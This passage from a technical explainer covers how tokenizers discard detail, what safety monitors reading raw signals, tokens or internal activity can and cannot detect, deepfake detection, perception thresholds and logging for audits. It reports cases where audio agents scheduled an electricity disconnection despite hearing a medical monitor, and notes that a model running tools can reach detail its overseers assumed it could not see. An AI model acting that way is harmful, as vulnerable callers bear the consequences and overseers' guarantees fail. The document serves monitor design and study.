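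Cutting out a patch also spreads each cycle over other frequencies, which is called spectral leakage. The strongest false signal is about 13 decibels below the real one, or roughly a fifth of its height, so a strong cycle can hide a weak one.

A single patch loses no information only if it covers the whole series, or if the series repeats exactly and the patch covers a whole number of periods. For hourly readings with a perfect daily cycle, patches of 24 or 48 readings meet this condition, but few real series repeat so exactly. Even then, the 1/L limit on separating frequencies applies.

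Aliasing, in which a fast cycle looks like a slow one, affects some models with a different design, which put every S-th reading into the same token. With S = 4, one token contains readings 1, 5, 9 and so on. At one reading per second, a three-second cycle then looks like a twelve-second cycle within each token. Aliasing can occur when the series contains a cycle faster than 1/(2S) cycles per reading, which in this example is one cycle every eight seconds.

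The distortions that Tian and colleagues describe as permanent losses are permanent only within each token. As with image patches, a program can put all the tokens from either design back in order and recover every reading. Tian and colleagues respond that models first process the tokens separately and have a limited capacity to combine them later. That is a reasonable argument that the model may miss the cycles, even though the full set of tokens preserves them.

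### What a frequency-based tokenizer gains

The TimeFT tokenizer splits a series into frequency bands, shifts each band down to low frequencies, and only then keeps every S-th value. The shifted bands contain no cycles too fast for this spacing, so aliasing doesn't occur. TimeFT has no trainable parameters and takes less than 1.4% of the time needed for one pass through the training data.

The table compares the original PatchTST with a version that uses TimeFT. The first two rows give the squared error when forecasting 96 steps ahead, so lower is better. The other rows give averages over ten classification datasets and five anomaly detection datasets.

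| Test | PatchTST | With TimeFT |
|---|---|---|
| Electric transformers (ETTm2), error | 0.181 | 0.162 |
| Road traffic, error | 0.403 | 0.395 |
| Classification, accuracy | 69.1% | 71.3% |
| Anomaly detection, F1 | 82.8% | 86.1% |

The two forecasting rows show the largest and smallest improvements among seven datasets, at 10.5% and 2.0%. In PhaseFormer, a model that builds each token from every S-th reading, TimeFT reduced the squared error by 1.4% to 7.5%.

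Better treatment of frequencies may not be the only reason for these gains. With a spacing of 16, TimeFT turns a series of 320 readings into 16 tokens of 340 numbers each. The model therefore receives 5,440 numbers instead of 320, and each token covers the whole series. Tian and colleagues acknowledge this redundancy but argue that it does no harm. It could account for much of the benefit, because the model no longer has to combine patches to detect a long cycle. The researchers did not test TimeFT in large pretrained forecasters such as Chronos-2, because training these is too expensive.

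### Storing the scale separately

UniTok, the tokenizer that Zhang and colleagues proposed in June 2026, keeps the scale information that would otherwise be lost. It normalizes the series using the minimum and maximum of the first 128 readings, and stores the two scale values as separate tokens. Computers commonly store such values in 32 bits, which UniTok divides into eight groups of four. Each group has 16 possible values and becomes one token. The number 3.14159, for example, becomes 4, 0, 4, 9, 0, F, D, 0.

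This step loses nothing, and it adds only 16 number tokens per series. The series 1, 2, 3 and the series 10, 20, 30 now have different tokens, which helps with tasks such as classification, where the absolute level may matter. The step also helps with the sensor that reads about 1,000, because its variation between 999 and 1,001 fills the whole normalized range.

UniTok still rounds the shape of the series to a finite set of codes, using a trained neural network as speech codecs do. Developers can no longer tell from a few bin edges which shapes will get the same token, so they have to train the network and then compare its tokens. The network may also round extreme values badly when they appear late in a series. If a sensor stays between 999 and 1,001 for its first 128 readings and then jumps to 1,100, the early readings are normalized to values between 0 and 1, and the jump to about 50.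 The stored scale is exact, but the network may have seen few such jumps in training.

Zhang and colleagues trained a forecaster on these discrete tokens. They report that it matches Chronos-Bolt, which doesn't use discrete tokens, but that it doesn't beat the best specialized models in every setting.

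## What a monitor can see that the model cannot

A forecaster that sorts temperatures into one-degree bins can't react to a rise from 20.2 to 20.4 degrees, but a simple alarm connected to the same thermometer can. The alarm is a monitor, meaning a person or system that checks a model's inputs, internal activity or outputs. What a monitor can notice depends on what it reads:

| What the monitor reads | Distinctions the tokenizer lost | Distinctions the model doesn't use |
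|---|---|---|
| The model's tokens | Can't recover them | May find them |
| The model's internal activity | Can't recover them | May find them if they are still there |
| A transcript of speech | Only if they change the words | Only if they change the words |
| The raw signal | May find them | May find them |

The first two rows follow from the data processing inequality, which limits a monitor that reads only the tokens just as it limits the model. A probe of the model's internal activity has the same limit, because the model computes that activity from the tokens. But a probe can be very useful for detecting unread distinctions. For example, the probes that recovered a moving shape's direction when the model couldn't name it would make a good monitor for direction.

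A monitor that reads the raw bytes of a text usually receives no more information than a subword model does, because byte-pair encoding is lossless. The letters may still be easier to use in byte form. More generally, a filter and the model it protects can read the same input differently.

### Combining two tokenizers

Suppose the model uses tokenizer T₁ and the monitor uses T₂. Together, the tokenizers fail to distinguish two inputs x and x' only if T₁(x) = T₁(x') and T₂(x) = T₂(x'). T₂ therefore helps only where it distinguishes inputs that T₁ maps to the same tokens.

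Two one-degree grids show how this works. Grid A has its edges at whole degrees, and grid B has them half a degree higher:

| Reading | Bin in grid A | Bin in grid B |
|---|---|---|
| 20.0 to 20.4 | 20 to 21 | 19.5 to 20.5 |
| 20.5 to 20.9 | 20 to 21 | 20.5 to 21.5 |
| 21.0 to 21.4 | 21 to 22 | 20.5 to 21.5 |
| 21.5 to 21.9 | 21 to 22 | 21.5 to 22.5 |

Each row has a different pair of bins, so the two grids together resolve half a degree, which neither can do alone. If the twenty readings are equally likely, grid A gives one bit of information, grid B gives 1.5 bits, and both together give two bits. Grid B gives more than grid A only because this range touches three of its bins. A full reading carries about 4.3 bits, so about 2.3 bits are still missing. For example, 20.2 and 20.4 have the same pair of bins.

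If grid B were shifted by a whole degree, it would add no information, because all its edges would coincide with those of grid A. A grid with two-degree bins and edges at even numbers would add none for the same reason. The monitor also needs its own connection to the thermometer. If it receives the value that the model's software decodes from a token, it gets 20.5 for every reading between 20 and 21, and no grid can recover the differences between those readings.

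A monitor that uses only grid B also merges some readings that the model can tell apart, such as 20.7 and 21.2. To get the full benefit, someone has to compare the outputs of both grids.

### What a lost distinction guarantees

A model has to treat inputs with the same tokens alike, which can be useful. For example, a voice assistant that receives only text can't discriminate between two callers by accent if their transcripts are identical. Testing its behaviour couldn't establish this as firmly, because tests cover only some of the possible inputs.

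An experiment in *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) shows why the condition about identical transcripts matters. Mangla wrote 183 telephone scenarios in which the caller's words stay the same but the sound changes, and in nearly all of them the right action changes too. Systems given the exact transcript never chose the right action for both versions of a call, since the two versions were the same text. But a pipeline that first transcribed the audio with Whisper got both right in 5% of 130 scenarios, because the two transcripts sometimes differed. Noise over the name of a drug, for instance, can change the transcribed word. The guarantee therefore covers particular pairs of inputs with identical tokens, not a whole category such as "tone of voice".

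Detail lost from the input may still reach the model another way, such as through a caption that describes what the picture no longer shows. Repeated measurements can also reveal it. Suppose a thermometer makes random errors of up to 0.2 degrees. If the true temperature is a steady 20.7, every reading falls into the 20-to-21 bin. If it is a steady 20.9, some readings reach 21 and fall into the next bin, so the model can tell the two temperatures apart from a long enough series.

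Tools weaken the guarantee further. A model that can run code may open the file with the original readings, and a tool that zooms in on the original image can give it new pixels. The model then receives the missing detail as new tokens. Anyone who relies on the model not seeing a distinction, for safety or privacy, therefore has to check everything the model can open as well as its first input.

The guarantee also doesn't make the model's behaviour safe, because a model that can't detect a smoke alarm won't misuse the sound but won't warn anyone about it either.

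### What transcripts leave out

In one of Mangla's scenarios, a customer agrees to have the electricity disconnected while a medical monitor beeps in the background. Utility rules then require the agent to pause the disconnection. Whisper's transcripts left out 11 of 13 such background sounds and 35 of 36 second voices. They also left out all the fillers and repetitions that Mangla had added to some calls.

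The benchmark compares 28 systems that process audio, a pipeline that chooses its actions from the transcript alone, and about 20 volunteers. The table shows how often each group carried out the routine request when the sound called for a protective step, and how often each took a protective step on an ordinary call.

| | Routine action when protection was needed | Protective action on an ordinary call |
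|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 58% | 15% |
| All 28 audio systems | 41% | 12% |
| Four leading audio systems | 34% | 18% |
| Volunteers | 18% | 21% |

The comparison with the volunteers is rough because they didn't see the written rules but knew that the voice mattered. Most of the voices were also synthetic, and distress may be easier or harder to hear in real callers.

Receiving the audio helps, but systems don't always use it. Of the 23 systems Mangla could test with both audio and text, only 11 responded to the sound significantly more than the transcript pipeline did. All four leading systems could identify the beeping medical monitor when asked, yet three of them scheduled the disconnection. Mangla estimates that perfect hearing would raise these systems' average score by only 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, while perfect decisions about what they already hear would raise it by 0.28.

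A monitor could help by listening to the call and describing the voice in words. On emotional calls where the instructions didn't state the relevant rule, Gemini 3.7 Flash chose the right action 40% of the time. With a description of the voice and the missing rule in its prompt, it reached 83%. The 83% is an upper limit because the descriptions came from the instructions that Mangla had used to generate the voices. Labels for emotions and sounds from a real transcriber improved the transcript pipeline by only about 0.06 points.

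*From Failure Taxonomy to Intervention* (2026) tests a content moderation model for a video and live-streaming platform on real recordings. The two sets of posts contain about 45,500 and 117,400 samples. The score measures how well the model ranks violations above other posts. Random guessing would score about 0.12 on the smaller set and 0.08 on the larger one.

| Input | Smaller set | Larger set |
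|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 0.447 | 0.559 |
| Audio, without adapting the rest of the model | 0.488 | 0.562 |
| Audio, with the whole model adapted | 0.554 | 0.580 |

The first two rows come closest to changing only the input, and the differences between them are small compared with the statistical uncertainty. Most of the improvement came from adapting the model to use the sound. According to the paper, the test also doesn't separate missing sounds from errors in the transcripts.

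Better transcription alone may not help a moderator much. In another comparison from the same paper, a model trained mainly to recognize words had a 20.3% error rate on a multilingual speech test, while one trained on a broader mix of audio tasks had 29.9%. But the second model moderated better, scoring 0.565 on the smaller set compared with the first model's 0.459.

*LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of models that judge the safety of spoken dialogues, found that the effect of transcription errors depends on the judge. The same change in transcripts made Gemini worse but helped Qwen2.5-Omni catch more unsafe dialogues. Adding audio mattered most where the transcripts were least accurate, but it didn't improve every measure. Developers should therefore test a monitor with the transcriber they will use.

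### Detecting synthetic speech

Developers of speech synthesizers mostly try to satisfy human listeners, so flaws may remain at high frequencies, where people hear less detail and mel bins are widest. A detector of synthetic speech may therefore do better with evenly spaced bins. *WaveFake* (2021), a collection of synthetic speech, explains that two common sets of audio features differ only in this spacing, and that the linear version keeps more high-frequency information. If 80 bins cover frequencies up to 8,000 hertz, about 20 mel bins lie above 4,000 hertz, compared with 40 evenly spaced ones.

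*An Initial Investigation for Detecting Vocoder Fingerprints of Fake Audio* (2022) tested whether detectors could tell which of eight vocoders had produced a recording. A vocoder is the part of a speech synthesizer that generates the sound wave. Across four detectors, the average F1 score was 97.5% with linear features and 94.0% with mel features. The paper suggests that linear features did better because the vocoders differed most at high frequencies. The high mel score still shows that most of the differences survived.

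The advantage of linear features also depends on the type of fake. *Attack Agnostic Dataset* (2022) found an advantage on collections of deepfakes, but little or none on ASVspoof, a standard set of attacks on speaker recognition systems. Its explanation is that these systems often use a wider range of frequencies than people do, so a successful attack can't leave obvious flaws in the high frequencies.

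*Does Audio Deepfake Detection Generalize?* (2022) compared features across twelve detector designs. Mel spectrograms consistently did worse than both ordinary spectrograms, which have evenly spaced frequencies, and constant-Q spectrograms, whose bins widen in proportion to frequency. The advantage of constant-Q is surprising if mel spectrograms do worse because their high-frequency bins are too wide, since constant-Q bins are wide there too. In the vocoder study, however, constant-Q features did slightly worse than mel features, at 91.3%. High-frequency detail probably explains only part of the difference.

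Unfamiliar recordings are a bigger problem for all these features. The twelve detectors did much worse on fakes collected from the internet, and some did no better than guessing. *A robust audio deepfake detection system via multi-view feature* (2024) reports the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where a detector misses fakes as often as it raises false alarms. Guessing gives 50%. With ordinary log spectrograms, the rate ranged from 5.7% on the easiest of three datasets to 52.9% on the hardest. On real-world recordings, HuBERT features had the lowest rate of any single feature type, at 27.5%, while LEAF, which learns its own bins, had 56.7%.

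Detectors can also underuse high frequencies that they receive. *SONAR* (2025) removed everything below 4,000 hertz from recordings and trained probes on the internal vectors of two detectors. The probes' equal error rates were 32.5% and 29.8%, and fell to 26.6% and 26.1% after training that emphasized high frequencies. The paper concludes that the original detectors ignored the high-frequency flaws, but "underused" would be more accurate because their probes did much better than guessing.

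Mel bins can even help a monitor. *AWARE* (2025) tested a detector of audio watermarks, which are hidden signals that mark a recording. After one kind of resynthesis, the detector with mel bins misread 1.6% of the watermark's bits, while the version without them misread 53.0%, about the same as random guessing would. Small changes to individual frequencies largely cancel out within a wide bin. Designers can choose a watermark that survives this averaging, but a synthesizer's accidental flaws may be lost.

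### Detecting generated images

An image generator can leave traces in a picture's content, such as a hand with six fingers, and in the fine patterns of neighbouring pixels. General vision-language models are better at noticing the content errors. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Align, Don't Blend*, separated the two in a controlled study. To isolate the pixel traces, they passed real photographs through the part of a generator that compresses and rebuilds images, which leaves the content almost unchanged. They tested content errors with implausible generated images, and degraded all the images heavily to hide the pixel traces.

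DINOv2, a model that processes only images, learned to recognize the pixel traces but had trouble with implausible content. Qwen-VL, a vision-language model, recognized implausible content but remained largely insensitive to the pixel traces even after training on them.

At least some of those traces survived the tokenizer. In *Deep Residual Injection for Full-Spectrum Forensic Signal Perception*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on every layer of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. At each layer, the probes distinguished real photographs from rebuilt ones about 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Retraining all of the language model's weights let it learn the traces, so its input evidently contained the necessary information. But the retraining also ruined the model's other abilities. Its accuracy on BLINK, a general test of visual perception, fell from 54.8% to 3.7%.

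This suggests using a separate detector for the pixel traces. Chen and colleagues trained DINOv2 on these traces and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on implausible content, then flagged an image if either model did. The pair averaged 91.8% on five sets of images from real-world sources. When the team instead trained each model alone on both kinds of data, Qwen reached 76.6% and DINOv2 only 46.0%.

Resizing and compression can erase the pixel traces that some monitors look for. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) tested detectors on 600 generated or edited images that had circulated online and 638 real photographs. The table gives averages for each type of detector. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on fake and real images.

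| Type of detector | Fakes found | False alarms | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten image-only detectors | 27.6% | 11.6% | 58.0% |
| Six language models specialized in detecting fakes | 38.7% | 17.8% | 60.4% |
| Eight general vision-language models | 51.9% | 5.6% | 73.1% |

Here the general models clearly did best, led by Gemini 3.8 Flash with 79.2%. The image-only detector that did best on eight older test sets, where it averaged 95.0%, scored 60.6%. The detector Lin and colleagues built to combine content and pixel traces reached only 55.8%.

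*Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) also found that older specialist detectors fail on newer fakes. They detected between 0% and 9.2% of 1,200 synthetic images meant to look like legal evidence, compared with an average of 44.1% for four general models and 65.4% for people. But the general models' average ranged from 97.6% for images by one generator to 5.9% for images by another, of which the best specialist detected 11.0%.

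The ranking reverses under other conditions. In *REALIS* (2026), detectors trained on the same dataset did better than general models that were not, although both became much less reliable in a harder version of the test. *Mirage* (2025) found that general models had trouble with fakes that had no visible flaws, while some specialized detectors did better. The best type of monitor therefore depends on which traces a fake leaves and whether the monitor was trained on similar images.

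General models also use clues outside the picture. For 126 of the fakes, Yu and colleagues had both the original post and a version cropped to the image. Cropping raised the image-only detectors' detection rate by 5.0 percentage points, perhaps because the picture then filled more of their input, but lowered the general models' rate by 12.8 points. The general models' rate fell by 44.8 points on 12 posts where cropping removed both a sign of AI generation, such as a watermark, and text about the supposed event, and rose by 1.1 points on 35 posts where it removed neither. A model may therefore recognize a fake from its surroundings even if it can't detect anything wrong with the pixels.

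Different detectors miss different images, so a second one can help. Gemini missed 240 of the 600 fakes, and an image-only detector called B-Free found 79 of those (33%). B-Free's rate on all fakes is 36%, so the two detectors' misses are nearly independent. A system that flags an image when either detector does finds 439 fakes, or 73.2%. Their false-alarm rates are 1.6% and 3.1%, so the combined rate is at most 4.7%. That gives a balanced accuracy of at least 84.2%, five points more than Gemini alone.

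B-Free is a favourable case because it raises so few false alarms. Combining an image-only detector with a general model in this way beat the general model alone in only 35 of the 80 pairs. At least three quarters of the detectors in every group also missed the same 96 fake images. Small edits were particularly hard to detect. For 17 of 20 edited photographs, most detectors classified both the original and the edited version as real.

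### Measuring a model's threshold

A monitor is most useful for changes that matter but are too small for the model to notice. To find them, researchers can borrow the "just noticeable difference" from the study of human perception. In August 2026, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Just Noticeable Difference Modeling for Token Compression in Vision-Language-Action Models*, gave a general definition that works for people and machines. It looks for the largest change Δ to an input x that satisfies

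D(r(x), r(x + Δ)) ≤ ε,

where r is the receiver's response, D measures the difference between two responses, and ε is the difference that one is willing to tolerate. The threshold thus belongs to a particular receiver and a particular kind of response. For robots, Li and colleagues compare the actions that a model chooses, such as how far the arm moves and turns. A model might describe two images in the same words and still move the arm differently, so a test based on its descriptions would miss the change.

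The tokenizer sets a minimum for this threshold, because a change that leaves the tokens the same can't alter the response. In the one-degree grid, a reading of 20.0 can rise by 0.9 degrees without leaving its bin, while a reading of 20.9 leaves it after a rise of 0.1. A threshold measured at a single starting point can be misleading, so a good test averages over many starting points.

Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models*, measured thresholds for 20 vision-language models. Their procedure goes as follows:

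1. Take an original image and make a series of versions with a gradually stronger change, usually in 50 steps.
2. Show the model the original with each version in turn and ask whether there is a noticeable difference.
3. Use a second model to reject answers whose explanation contradicts the "yes" or "no".
4. Record the first step at which the model notices the difference, but only if it also does so at the next two steps.
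5. Average the result over many images.

The fourth step guards against lucky answers. It also helps when a model's sensitivity doesn't increase steadily, as with the coloured grids that became harder to read at certain cell widths.

The table gives the average thresholds for people and the two best models. Lower numbers mean greater sensitivity. The scale has 50 steps, except for JPEG compression, which has 100.

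| Change | People | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Brightness | 8.9 | 20.3 | 19.7 |
| Contrast | 3.4 | 15.0 | 15.6 |
| JPEG compression | 52.7 | 41.3 | 44.4 |
| Text watermark | 1.7 | 25.2 | 20.4 |
| Viewing angle | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

The models matched people on blur and were more sensitive to JPEG compression, but they needed a much stronger text watermark than people did to notice it. People could therefore be useful monitors for watermarks, and models for compression. The human figures come from only 12 participants, who looked for flicker in an image, which may be easier than comparing two still pictures. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may be more sensitive.

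The wording of the question also affects the result. When the researchers named the type of change in the question, four models' thresholds fell by an average of 38.4% for blur and 68.1% for banding (visible steps in a smooth colour gradient). The images were the same, so the models must have received details they hadn't previously reported. A high threshold is therefore weak evidence that the tokenizer lost a detail.

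Comparing a model's input tokens, probe results and answers can show whether tokenization removed a small change or the model failed to report it. If a sensor's tokens change only when the reading moves by at least 0.5 degrees, and the model reports only changes of 3 degrees or more, a probe may be able to detect the changes in between. To detect changes smaller than 0.5 degrees, the monitor has to read the sensor itself, because the tokens don't record them.

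Such tests should also include pairs of identical inputs. In a preliminary test, the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B reported a difference in contrast in 75% of comparisons at a level where people noticed none. The model may have been very sensitive, or it may have tended to answer "yes" regardless of the input.

### What to log

A log that stores only text doesn't show which of several possible token sequences a language model received. Suppose a model made a mistake because its input was split into single letters. If a developer encodes the logged text again, the tokenizer produces the usual sequence, and the mistake may not recur.

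The same issue affects text the model writes. The model may produce a word from an unusual combination of tokens, which the tokenizer would replace with the usual one if it encoded the text again. Anyone who then recalculates the model's probabilities or internal activity from the text, instead of from stored token numbers, is studying a different sequence from the one the model produced.

Token numbers alone are not enough either, because nobody can use them to test whether a finer tokenizer or a monitor of the raw signal would have caught a fault. Yu and colleagues could measure the effect of cropping only because they had kept both the original posts and the cropped images.

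A useful log contains the raw input, the token numbers, and the exact versions and settings of the tokenizer and the preprocessing software. The token numbers can't be decoded without the right vocabulary. A developer can use these records to run the raw input through the pipeline again and compare the result with the stored tokens. A mismatch shows that some step has changed or that the log is incomplete. For images and sounds that reach the model as long lists of vectors, it may be more practical to store the resized image or resampled recording and recompute the vectors when needed.

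Raw input takes up much more space than tokens. An hour of speech at 16,000 samples per second is about 115 megabytes, compared with about 0.2 megabytes as learned codes. Recordings also reveal people's voices and whatever happens in the background, so keeping them creates a privacy risk that a transcript may avoid. One compromise is to keep all raw input for a short time and store it longer only for incidents and a random sample of ordinary cases. The random sample can include problems that the monitor missed and therefore didn't mark as incidents.
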